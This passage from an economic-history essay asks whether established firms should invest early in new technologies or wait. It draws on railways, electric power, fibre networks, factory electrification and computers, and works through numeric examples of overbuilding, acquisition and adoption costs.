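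The small number of displacements is better evidence for waiting. About 28 of the 36 technologies never displaced the leading firm, so a leader that invested heavily in every new technology would often have responded to a threat that did not materialize. But some leaders may have kept their position because they invested, and the count does not distinguish them from leaders that did nothing.

Sood and Tellis also found that a firm disruption typically happened about ten years after the new technology had overtaken the old one in performance, so many leaders would have had time to respond after the new technology had proved itself. They would have had more reason to hurry if it was cheaper than the established technology when it entered the market, because such technologies were more likely to displace the leader. Most new technologies were more expensive at entry.

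Some of the technologies had not finished spreading when the study ended. RCA introduced LED lighting in 1971, but Sood and Tellis still described incandescent bulbs as dominant in 2010, so a firm that made only incandescent bulbs would have looked safe for almost 40 years. LEDs have since largely replaced those bulbs.

Historical samples can also miss incumbents that failed early and left few records. Birkinshaw reduced this problem by choosing 58 firms that led six industries in 1990 and following them to 2020, whatever happened to them. In pharmaceuticals, electricity supply and car manufacturing, all the incumbents survived or merged, and most did very well. However, the sample leaves out smaller incumbents, which had less money and fewer complementary assets. Counting mergers alongside survival may also hide some failures, since a struggling firm may merge because it has no better option.

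### Investing in old and new technology together

Incumbents that survived a change of technology often kept spending throughout it. In 2013 Anna Bergek and her co-authors described how successful incumbents in the car and gas turbine industries kept improving their existing technology while they learned the new one, then combined the two in better products. They called this "creative accumulation". A hybrid car, for example, needs both a good petrol engine and a good electric motor, and an established carmaker already has the engine. The researchers argued that earlier theories overestimated how easily entrants could destroy an industry and underestimated how well incumbents could absorb new technology.

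Creative accumulation supports the claim that incumbents can use what they already have, but not that they can save money by waiting. A firm has to pay for the old technology and the new one at the same time, and the two businesses may compete for money and staff. Bergek and her co-authors also found that after a new technology arrived, competition between incumbents could become so intense that some dropped out years later. An incumbent in such an industry may be safe from entrants but still need to keep up with its old rivals.

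The car industry has also changed since then. The established carmakers that Birkinshaw studied had survived or merged by 2020, and they still sold far more cars than Tesla, an entrant that made only electric cars. But that year investors valued Tesla more highly than any of them, and it had gained much of the industry's market value.

Even a firm that plans to buy technology needs to do some research of its own. Rothaermel and Hill argue that a firm has to understand a new technology to recognise which version is promising and to work with the people who developed it. They predicted that research ability would help incumbents most in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where newcomers wanted to work with them anyway, and their results broadly supported this. In such industries an incumbent can put off the largest investments, but it is risky to stop learning about the technology.

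### Buying a new firm or selling the old one

An established firm can buy a new company with a single payment instead of spending years developing the technology itself. The price depends partly on how much the new company needs the established firm's other assets, so buying in is easiest for firms that those assets already protect well. A small biotechnology company that cannot afford clinical trials may accept an alliance on terms that favour the drug company. A computer maker that can sell through ordinary shops can refuse an alliance, so the established firm may have to offer a high price for the whole company. Rothaermel and Hill therefore expected financial strength to matter most in industries where the assets needed to sell a new product are generic, as ordinary shops are.

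Drug companies used both methods. Most of the companies Birkinshaw studied made only small investments in biotechnology before 2000, usually through research alliances. Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb still earned less than 5 per cent of their drug sales from biological drugs in 2005. After several of these drugs had succeeded, the companies that had held back bought biotechnology firms. By 2020 every established company in the group earned at least 10 per cent of its drug sales from biological drugs. A few of the new firms, including Amgen and Gilead, stayed independent and became very successful.

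Acquisition can also work in the other direction, with a firm that has mastered the new technology buying one that has not. In *Mergers as Reallocation*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004) model an economy in which this happens. All capital uses an old technology until a new one appears that produces slightly more from each unit of capital. Firms can then build new capital from scratch, take over an old firm and convert its assets, or buy the assets of an old firm that closes.

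In the model, buyers take over old capital and convert the easiest assets first. They stop when converting one more unit would cost as much as the difference in price between new capital and old. If a unit of new capital is worth 1 and a unit of old capital is worth 0.97, buyers profit by converting any old unit that costs less than 0.03 to convert.

Jovanovic and Rousseau then simulated the model with figures chosen to resemble the American economy. They assumed that a merger costs about 6 per cent of the acquired firm's value and that closing a firm and selling its assets costs about 35 per cent. The whole economy switched to the new technology in 15 years with mergers and 46.7 years without them. But mergers raised output by only 0.27 per cent, because new investment and closures eventually brought about the same switch and because rapid conversion is itself expensive.

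In the model, the owners of an old firm that falls behind need not lose much. Their capital loses some value when the new technology arrives, but they can sell it to someone who will use it better. The loss is small partly because the assumed improvement is small, at half a percentage point of extra output per unit of capital each year. The model also leaves out market power, so an old firm has no monopoly profits for an entrant to take away. Managers may do badly even when shareholders do well. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite evidence that about 40 per cent of the managers of acquired firms leave after a takeover, compared with about 10 per cent before it.

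Selling was also less common during electrification than it is in the model. From 1890 to 1930, firms that left the American stock market because they failed, closed or lost investors' interest made up an average of 1.33 per cent of its value a year, and takeover targets made up 0.61 per cent. From 1970 to 2000, the figures were 0.15 and 1.97 per cent. One explanation Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest is that the stock market had grown much larger, making it easier for a firm to find a suitable partner. An established firm that fell behind in 1900 may not have found a buyer.

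### When the complementary asset loses its value

Waiting is much more dangerous if the new technology replaces the asset that was supposed to protect the firm. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018), in *Discontinuities, Competition, and Cooperation*, distinguish technologies that make an incumbent's knowledge obsolete from those that make its factories or distribution obsolete, and predict a different response in each case.

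| | Incumbents' complementary assets still needed | Incumbents' complementary assets no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbents' knowledge still needed** | Incumbents mainly compete with each other | Incumbents cooperate with each other against entrants |
| **Incumbents' knowledge no longer needed** | Incumbents form alliances with entrants or buy them | Incumbents compete with entrants and have little to offer them |

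Biotechnology belongs in the bottom left cell because drug companies' expertise in chemistry lost value but their sales forces did not. Cozzolino and Rothaermel expect incumbents to form alliances with entrants when patents protect the entrants' knowledge well, and to buy them when protection is weak.

The internet put many publishers and broadcasters in the top right cell. They still knew how to produce news and television programmes, but customers no longer needed their printing presses or broadcasting networks to receive them. American television networks responded by jointly setting up the streaming service Hulu. Cozzolino and Rothaermel offer their claims as predictions for others to test, and an incumbent may not know which cell it is in until the technology has developed further. It may also have less time to find out if the technology changes how customers use a product. In Birkinshaw's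 six industries, such technologies took years to develop, while those that changed how firms made a product usually took decades.

### The price of buying late

Even if its assets keep their value, an incumbent that waits may have to pay much more for the technology. Suppose two versions of a technology look equally promising and only one will succeed. A firm with a strong sales force can spend 20 now to develop one of them, and it earns profits of 60 if it picks the right one. Otherwise it loses the 20 but can still buy the successful version later. A firm that buys later earns only 50 because it misses the first few years of sales.

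| Price of buying later | Average gain from investing now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 15 | 10 |

Waiting is better until the price of buying later reaches 30, which is 50% more than the cost of investing early. If there were four equally promising versions instead of two, waiting would be better at any of these prices, because an early investment would usually go to the wrong version. If a firm without a sales force could earn only 25 by buying late, then at a later price of 20 it would gain 5 by waiting and an average of 12.5 by investing now. A weaker firm may therefore do better to invest early in a technology that a strong incumbent should wait for.

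Drug companies' purchases show the risks of both buying early and waiting. Eli Lilly bought the biotechnology company Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it for $10 million ten years later, according to Birkinshaw. Roche paid $2.1 billion for a controlling stake in Genentech in 1990, and its three best-selling drugs of the 2010s came from Genentech. AstraZeneca and Sanofi waited much longer, and AstraZeneca paid $15.6 billion for MedImmune while Sanofi paid $20 billion for Genzyme. These prices alone do not show that waiting was a mistake, because the later buyers avoided losses like Lilly's and acquired companies that already had drugs on the market. But a firm can buy late only if its old business still earns enough to cover the higher price.

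## The view that builders of a new technology rarely keep its gains

Many of the companies that built railways, power systems and fibre-optic networks went bankrupt, which allowed later owners to buy their lines and cables for much less than the original cost. According to an article in FA Magazine (2025), the builders went bust in all three cases, but the tracks, grids and cables stayed in use, largely under new owners. The economist Paul Krugman (2025) argues more generally in *What history can teach us about AI frenzy* that a technology can transform the economy without earning much for the businesses at its cutting edge.

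Adopters can do well at the same time, partly at the builders' expense. For example, when a railway charges too little to cover its debts, the firms that ship goods on it get cheap transport.

### How competing networks drive prices down

Most of the cost of a network comes before its first customer. Once a railway has its track or a telephone company has its cables, carrying one more load or one more call costs very little. Eli Noam (2006) argues in *Fundamental instability* that this leads telecommunications companies to build too much. Each company expands to lower its average costs, and together they build far more capacity than customers need. Competition then pushes prices towards the cost of carrying the next call, which is too low to pay for the network.

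Suppose a railway costs 1,000 to build and owes its lenders 60 a year. It carries 100 loads a year, charges 1 per load, and spends 0.20 to carry each one. Then a rival builds an identical line beside it and takes half the traffic.

| Per line, each year | One line | Two lines at the old price | Two lines after a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per load | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Loads carried | 100 | 50 | 50 |
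| Revenue | 100 | 50 | 15 |
| Running costs | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Left for lenders and shareholders | 80 | 40 | 5 |

With two lines, neither company can pay its lenders even at the old price. Each cuts its price to win traffic from the other, because any price above 0.20 is better than an empty train. If the price settles at 0.30, shippers pay 30 a year in total instead of 100, and both companies default. Both lines stay open, because each still earns 5 a year more than it costs to run. Someone who buys one of them out of bankruptcy for 50 therefore earns 10 per cent a year.

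The owners can end the price war by merging and raising prices again, but governments often respond by regulating what they charge. A regulator typically allows a price that covers running costs and a fair return on capital. If it allowed a 6 per cent return on the cost of one line, the merged railway could charge 0.80 a load instead of 1. Such regulation limits what a builder can earn in good years, and it may come too late to help those who lost money in the price war.

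### British railways in the 1840s

Investment in British railways peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's entire budget was about £50 million, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Almost all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. In 1846, Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new line, nearly twice the length of the network a year earlier, though companies did not build all of it.

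Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly expecting railway revenue to grow from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by about 1850, which would have been more than a tenth of national output. Revenue grew quickly, but only to £15 million in 1852, two and a half times its 1845 level.

Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which were first sold at £50. They rose to £120 and for some years paid a 10 per cent dividend, but by late 1849 they were worth £20, so anyone who had bought at the peak had lost five sixths of their money. Darwin's shares in a stronger company, the London and North Western, were down by about 55 per cent. Economists disagree about whether the earlier prices were irrational.

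Construction continued long after investors lost enthusiasm. Even in 1850 the companies spent more than they had in any year before 1845, because finishing a half-built line for a small return was better than abandoning it. As in the example of the two railways, the money they had already spent led companies to keep adding capacity to a market that had too much.

Railway companies tried to forecast demand by hiring "traffic takers" to count the goods and passengers already moving by road and canal, then estimating a new line's revenue from the count. This method had worked very well for the lines of the 1830s but failed in the 1840s, partly because it did not allow for competition among the new railways.

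Railway enthusiasts expected Britain to have 20,000 to 30,000 miles of line by about 1850. They were roughly right about the size, but the network did not reach its peak of about 24,000 miles until the early 1920s. Revenue reached £109 million in 1905, but at a discount rate of 5 per cent, £100 due in fifty years is worth only about £9 to an investor today. Users, however, benefited from the day the lines opened. Before the railways, carrying coal a dozen miles from the mine could double its price, even where the roads were good.

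An earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, was about half as large. Its shares also collapsed, but the lines prospered and their owners eventually earned more than they could have elsewhere. In Harford (2025), *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Odlyzko calls the 1830s boom a success for investors who persevered, unlike the booms of the 1840s and 1860s. Railways therefore paid one group of British builders but not the next, which had to compete with lines that already served many of the best routes.

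### American railways to the 1890s

American railway companies laid 33,000 miles of track in the few years after 1868, often in remote areas, according to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026). They borrowed heavily to do it. EconoFact explains that the companies eventually had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Many went bankrupt, one of New York's largest banks failed too, and the financial panic of 1873 followed. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, counts more than a hundred bankrupt railways.

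When a railway went bankrupt, its owners usually changed but its trains kept running. According to Mihir Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate combined bankrupt companies into the Southern Railway, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track. He says even these consolidated owners struggled to pay their debts. Track from the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s.

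Kshirsagar's explanation is that most of the benefit went to the rest of the economy. He cites the economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, who found that railways can substantially raise productivity across an economy in which labour and capital are stuck in less productive uses. For example, a mill might earn $1.50 from each extra dollar it spent on workers and materials if it had a market for more cloth. When a railway gives it that market, the mill expands. The economy gains the additional 50 cents on each dollar as well as the saving on transport, while the railway earns only its freight charge.

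The railways could have become rich even if the whole economy gained a lot, and Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) argues that some did. The federal government gave railway companies land along their routes, which rose in value when the trains came, and lent them money for thirty years at low interest. The companies then issued their own bonds secured on the same assets. In towns with only one line, they charged as much as customers would pay. Sending freight a short distance from such a town could cost twice as much per unit of weight as sending it farther on a route where railways competed.

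These two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A railway could keep much of the gain if it had no rival, but shippers kept more where lines competed. Promoters could also profit from land however the railway's bonds performed. The losses among bondholders in 1873 are therefore good evidence of overbuilding, but they don't show that everyone who built a railway lost money.

### Electric power and the collapse of 1932

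Samuel Insull built a group of electric power companies that collapsed in 1932. Kshirsagar puts investors' losses at more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money. Debt was a larger problem than price wars, which explain little of the losses because power companies in the 1920s seldom ran competing wires to the same customers. Insull controlled his power companies through layers of holding companies, which owned shares in the companies below them and borrowed against those shares.

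A small example shows why this was dangerous. Suppose a power company is worth 100 and owes 50, which leaves its shares worth 50. A holding company owns all of those shares and owes 25, so its own shares are worth 25. A second holding company owns all of the first one's shares and owes 12.5, which leaves 12.5 for its shareholders. If the power company's value falls by an eighth, to 87.5, the shareholders at the top have nothing left, even though the power stations run as before.

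The generating plants of the 1920s and 1930s lasted forty to fifty years, and factories kept using their electricity to reorganise production. Commonwealth Edison, Insull's main power company in Chicago, still supplies the city. His investors' losses are therefore stronger evidence against the way he financed the companies than against the business of generating electricity. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the holding companies.

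### Fibre networks from 1996 to 2003

Publicly traded US telecommunications companies raised their capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002, according to Mark Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. Fordahl (2002) reported in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* that dozens of companies had spent about $90 billion in five years on nearly 40 million miles of fibre. That length must count each strand in a cable separately.

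Many of the telecoms companies that built fiber networks believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNet, a part of WorldCom. Yochi Dreazen traced its spread in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. Traffic had grown at about that rate in 1995 and 1996, but afterwards it roughly doubled each year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 2,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by eight.

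Companies also duplicated each other's work. One telecommunications consultant told Gerena that he could not drive down a major street in Washington without meeting a trench, as each company laid fibre beside what another had laid the month before. Meanwhile, engineers increased the capacity of each strand from 625,000 simultaneous telephone calls in 1996 to 150 million in the laboratory by 2002. A company could therefore face a large increase in competing capacity even if no one laid more fibre.

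Noam reports that prices for circuits fell by 50 to 70 per cent a year between 1998 and 2003. At 60 per cent a year, a price falls to about 1 per cent of its starting level in five years. The American industry lost more than $1 trillion in market value and 180,000 jobs, and the World Bank counts 23 bankruptcies up to the collapse of WorldCom in 2002. Among suppliers, JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a single year, and the fibre manufacturer Corning laid off 12,000 workers. Lightwave's *KMI forecasts worldwide fiber demand to rebound in 2004* put the stock of uninstalled fibre at up to 15 million kilometres. But much of the fibre laid in the 1990s is still in use, and online shops, streaming services and cloud computing companies built their businesses on such networks.

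### How much of the fibre was unused

Accounts of this bust often include the claim that companies were using only 2.7 per cent of their fibre. The World Bank repeated it in 2026, citing Dreazen's 2002 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, which credits the figure to the research firm TeleGeography.

TeleGeography's figure of 2.7 per cent was probably the lit share of the network's potential capacity, like its other estimates from the period, so it does not mean that 97 per cent of the cables were idle. A fibre is "lit" when a company has connected the equipment that sends light through it, and each lit fibre can carry many channels, which are separate wavelengths of light. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), TeleGeography estimated that 10 per cent of fibres carried traffic and that companies had lit 10 per cent of the channels on those fibres, which comes to 1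 per cent of what the network could have carried with every channel on every fibre in use. The firm put the lit share of potential capacity at 1.3 per cent for routes into Chicago and 1.8 per cent for Europe.

In March 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch gave a similar figure, 3 per cent, for a different measure, the average share of available capacity that was carrying traffic. Hardy (2002) complained in *Is too much fiber not enough?* that people kept confusing such figures, which vary enormously depending on what is measured.

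| Estimate | Share | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Available US capacity carrying traffic, on average, 2001 | 3% | Merrill Lynch |
| US carriers' fibre that was lit, 2001 | 35% | Merrill Lynch |
| Fibres carrying traffic, about 2003 | 10% | TeleGeography |
| Potential capacity into Chicago that was lit, about 2003 | 1.3% | TeleGeography |

Average use of a network is always low because it needs enough capacity for its busiest moments. In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), Merrill Lynch's analysts put average use between 1985 and 1990 at about 15 per cent, so 3 per cent was about a fifth of normal. Their figure also left out the spare capacity that carriers keep in case a line fails, which was about 40 per cent of a typical network.

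Laying spare fibre can also be sensible, because digging the trench and getting permission cost far more than the glass. A company therefore saves money by burying up to 432 strands at once and lighting them later. The carrier Qwest said in a 2001 filing that lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). On those figures, a company with unlit fibre had spent only a third to a half of the full cost. The glut was also uneven. The consulting firm TeleChoice studied 22 major American routes in 2001 and found that only four were close to a glut. The collapse in prices is better evidence of overbuilding than the figures for unused fibre.

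### Charging by weight, kilowatt-hour or bandwidth

Competition and debt explain why many builders lost money. Kshirsagar argues that the owners that survived, often as local monopolies, did not later collect more of the gains because they charged for use and could not claim a share of what their customers earned. Railways charged by weight and distance, power companies by the kilowatt-hour, and telecommunications companies by bandwidth or a monthly subscription. A factory with a brilliant new product paid the same rate for electricity as one making ordinary goods.

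He gives two other reasons. The owners knew how much customers used but very little about which uses were profitable, so they could not easily charge more to the customers who profited most. They also lacked the skills to take over their customers' businesses. Running a railway gave a company no experience of farming, and telecommunications companies were poorly placed to compete with internet retailers in the late 1990s. Some owners tried to expand in this way, but regulators stopped railways from using their position to dominate other industries.

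Charging every customer the same price limits a monopolist's share of the gain, but the monopolist can still keep most of it. The monopolist in the earlier example made each unit for $60 and sold 20 units at $80, earning $400 without knowing anything about individual customers. Its customers gained $200 in total, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, so the monopolist kept two thirds of the total gain. Customers keep most of the gain only when something holds the price near cost, which in these industries meant competition or regulation.

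Regulation also came too late to explain why American railways went bankrupt in 1873. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, and Kshirsagar says it did not effectively limit railway rates until nearly two decades later. But regulation helps explain why the owners could not recover those losses by charging monopoly prices after consolidation.

### How often build-outs end in a bust

These three build-outs are famous partly because they ended badly, so we can't tell from them how common such losses are. William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies from three centuries and identified some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, including British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak (Warren and Gildea,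 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*).

The sample covers only technologies that had a build-out boom, about a quarter of those Gildea examined. Warren and Gildea's summary gives no threshold for a boom or a bust, and the result could depend on both. Defining booms by how sharply share prices rose, for instance, would probably yield more busts than defining them by spending. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites an older study with a similar rate, in which 37 of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries led to bubbles.

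Investors can still make money in a bust, depending on when they bought. Someone who bought shares at 30 per cent of their eventual peak price would still be 40 per cent ahead after the price fell 58 per cent from that peak. Someone who bought at the peak would need the price to rise by 138 per cent to recover. The British railways of the 1830s would count as a bust by their share prices, yet patient investors did well. Three in four build-out booms ended in a bust, but the share of builders that lost money over the life of their networks could be higher or lower.

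### Builders that prospered and buyers that paid less

AT&T is the clearest case of a builder that did well for decades. Before the US government broke it up in 1984, it accounted for 83 per cent of the country's telephone network activity and equipment manufacturing. From 1920 to the end of the century, the industry's revenue grew by an average of 8.4 per cent a year and fell in only three years, all during the Depression. Noam says investors treated AT&T's shares like bonds because the dividends were so steady.

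AT&T had earlier faced the kind of competition that ruined other builders. When rivals entered the American telephone business in the 1890s, prices fell and the industry's yearly growth rose from 6.3 to 21.5 per cent. In Stockholm, competition cut monthly charges from $40 to $12. The American entrants eventually failed or sold out, and the industry returned to monopoly, now under regulation, for three quarters of a century. Regulation limited AT&T's prices, but it also kept out a second network that would have driven them down. AT&T's success is an exception to the claim that builders rarely keep the gains, but it supports the explanation that competing capacity takes those gains away.

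Equipment makers can also outlast the networks they supply. General Electric, formed in 1892 from Edison's company and a competitor, sold machinery to power companies and was still strong enough in the 1970s to overtake EMI in scanners. But we can't infer from its long life what its early shareholders earned, and the losses at JDS Uniphase show that suppliers can decline along with their customers.

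Later owners sometimes bought networks for a tiny fraction of what they had cost to build. Investors had put about $6 billion into Iridium, a satellite telephone company that went bankrupt in 1999, and its buyers paid $25 million, according to Caslon. A profit of $5 million a year would be a 20 per cent return for the buyers, but less than 0.1 per cent for the original investors.

The fibre company Level 3 Communications survived the bust, but its early shareholders lost nearly everything. Its shares had already fallen by more than 95 per cent when it raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. It also had to compete with other networks that had shed their debts in bankruptcy and, as Dreazen warned, could undercut everyone else.

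Incumbents had an advantage over entrants because they already had customers. In February 2002 an AT&T spokesman told Fordahl that other carriers had built networks in the hope that customers would come, while AT&T's customers were already there. Fordahl listed WorldCom among the carriers with this advantage, but WorldCom filed for bankruptcy later that year. An incumbent could not avoid the damage simply by refusing to build, either. Its rivals' new cables lowered the price of long-distance capacity even for carriers that had laid none, so the builders' losses do not show that it was safe to stay out.

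## What electricity, computers and the internet cost the firms that adopted them

If established firms had to invest heavily or decline, an ordinary adopter of electricity or computers should have faced high costs and lost ground by delaying. The costs should have been small, or lower for later adopters, if firms could wait. Factories are a good place to start because engineers at the time recorded the costs and benefits of each way of using electricity.

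### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how an American factory distributed power in the 1880s. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

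Many New England textile mills electrified in the simplest way, by using a motor to turn their old shafts. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could use power from a dam upriver, but the looms ran as before. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for firms that needed little power. Large plants could still run more cheaply on steam.

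A more ambitious method, called group drive, divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A factory could stop one group while the others kept working, and it typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in this way. In 1893 a South Carolina textile mill chose group drive even though it was the most expensive bid the mill received. The design was expected to reduce dirt in the air and the risk of fire.

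The last step was unit drive, which put a motor on every machine. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because a shared motor only has to meet the average demand of its group, while a machine's own motor has to meet that machine's peak. But the factory no longer needed shafts and belts, or a roof strong enough to hold them. Unit drive usually cost modestly more to install than group drive.

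Unit drive brought most of the gains. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move materials through the space that shafts and belts had filled. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Firms pleased with the results were probably more likely to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

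Even a smaller gain in output would have been worth far more than the coal saved, because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production. Suppose a factory spends 1,000 a year, half of it on materials, to make 100 units. If coal is 3 per cent of its costs and it burns a quarter less, the cost of a unit falls from 10 to about 9.93. If it instead makes 25 per cent more with the same workers and machines, only its spending on materials rises, so it makes 125 units for 1,125, or 9 each. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

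### Why old factories kept their shafts

Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929. These figures include motors that turned old shafts as well as motors that each drove a single machine (unit drive), so they overstate how many factories had reorganised. Devine thinks unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

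Manufacturing industries kept roughly the same ranking by electric share from 1889 to 1954. Across the 15 sectors that Jovanovic and Rousseau studied, the rankings for those two years had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. Lasting differences between industries therefore seem to have mattered a lot. Printers, for example, needed clean and steady power and owned more than a quarter of the motor capacity in manufacturing in 1889.

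Some of the delay was outside the adopters' control. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for unit drive. Public electricity supply was also limited. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent of it. A factory that electrified early often had to pay for a generating plant as well as motors.

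But according to David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, the pace was slow before the 1920s mainly because it did not pay to replace factories that still worked. A simple cost example shows why.

| Cost per unit of output | Existing factory with shafts | New factory with shafts | New electrified factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Cost of construction | Already spent | 3 | 3 |
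| Cost that matters for the decision | 9 | 12 | 10 |

A firm that needs a new factory should build an electrified one, which saves it 2 a unit, but a firm with a working factory should keep it, because replacing it would raise the cost from 9 to 10.

The old factory can still become less profitable. If its product sold for 12 before electrification, the owner earned 3 a unit above running costs. Once competitors have built enough electrified factories to push the price down to 10, the owner earns only 1. Rebuilding would not restore the lost profit, because a new factory would only just cover its cost. The owner does best to wait until the old factory wears out before rebuilding.

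Many firms built new factories in the 1920s. From 1919 to 1929, manufacturing output grew by more than 5 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital it used, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute part of this to lighter, single-storey buildings without shafts and to materials moving through them faster. Electrification could therefore reduce the capital needed by a firm that was going to build anyway.

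David and Wright think that changes in how firms hired and kept workers contributed to the productivity surge, along with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer.

### The gain from waiting for cheaper computers

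By Jovanovic and Rousseau's dating, the computer era was more than 30 years old in 2003, yet computer equipment and software still made up less than a tenth of the American capital stock. The share looks larger if the measure leaves out buildings and counts the services that equipment provides each year. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that computers' share of these services rose from 0.56 per cent in 1979 to 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 18.4 per cent in 1992. Computers become obsolete quickly, so a dollar's worth of them has to provide more services each year than a dollar's worth of longer-lasting machinery.

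Firms can spend a lot each year on a technology even when it makes up a small share of their capital stock. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, in *Location and the Diffusion of the Commercial Internet*, cite an estimate that American businesses spent $466 billion on information technology in 2000.

Falling prices gave firms a reason to delay some of this spending. The 10,000-fold fall in computer prices over four decades averages about 21 per cent a year. Suppose a computer costs 100 today, its price falls by 20 per cent a year, and it will save the firm that buys it 15 a year indefinitely. If the firm can earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere, those savings are worth 187.5 at the time of purchase.

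| When the firm buys | Price of the computer | Net gain, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 87.5 |
| In 1 year | 80 | 99.5 |
| In 2 years | 64 | 105.9 |
| In 3 years | 51.2 | 108.2 |
| In 4 years | 41.0 | 107.7 |

Buying now is profitable, but waiting three years is more profitable. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that this gain from waiting may be one reason computers spread more slowly than electricity. Competition can remove the gain. If a rival's computer also reduced the firm's profit by 15 a year until the firm bought its own, the firm would do best to buy immediately.

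The gain from waiting also depends on which price the firm faces. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimate that the price of computing services, including software, fell only 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993. If the price in the example fell by 8 per cent a year, waiting would add less than 1 to the firm's gain. Jack Triplett argued that prices actually fell faster than Sichel estimated. David replied that larger programs used up much of the extra processing power, so a computer twice as fast did not do twice as much useful work.

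Electricity prices also fell, by 6.8 per cent a year in the decade after about 1902 and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. But factories had less reason to wait for lower prices than computer buyers did. A factory that bought its power from a utility paid month by month, so it benefited from later price cuts even if it adopted early, whereas a firm that bought a computer in 1985 had already paid the 1985 price. A factory that had built its own generating plant was closer to the computer buyer's position.

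Early buyers also risked choosing equipment that soon went out of use. In the 1970s many offices bought dedicated word processors, machines designed only to produce documents. Personal computers displaced them in the mid-1980s, partly because independent companies kept writing new software for personal computers.

### Training and reorganisation

The price of a computer was only part of what it cost to use one. David gives the example of a company whose staff wrote letters on personal computers. The company also had to set standard formats, repair the machines, run file servers and keep backup copies. Most companies never added up these costs. Many also used personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes, so they paid for both. David compares this with group drive, in which factories bought motors but kept many of their shafts.

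*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how such costs distort the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around new software. Output falls to 90 that year, so the firm appears 10 per cent less productive, although the new procedures are valuable. The next year all 100 workers are back in production and make 106 units with the new procedures. Productivity then appears to jump, because the statistics never counted the work that made the increase possible.

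Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing in a general-purpose technology and overstate it once the investment pays off. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

Firms rarely record this spending as an investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer its value from share prices. If a dollar of computer equipment tends to go with more than a dollar of market value, they treat the extra as the value of the training and new procedures that came with the equipment. Their adjusted measure of American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware.

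These percentages describe the productivity of the whole economy, so a particular firm can't use them to work out how much it will have to spend. The model also assumes that firms face competition. If some of the firms' extra market value came from monopoly profits or investors' optimism, the method would wrongly attribute it to training and reorganisation.

The J-curve also limits the gain from waiting. Next year's computer may cost 20 per cent less, but the firm will still have to train its staff, whose wages will probably not have fallen. Waiting can reduce the cost of training only if other firms or consultants work out better methods in the meantime.

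### Basic and advanced uses of the internet in 2000

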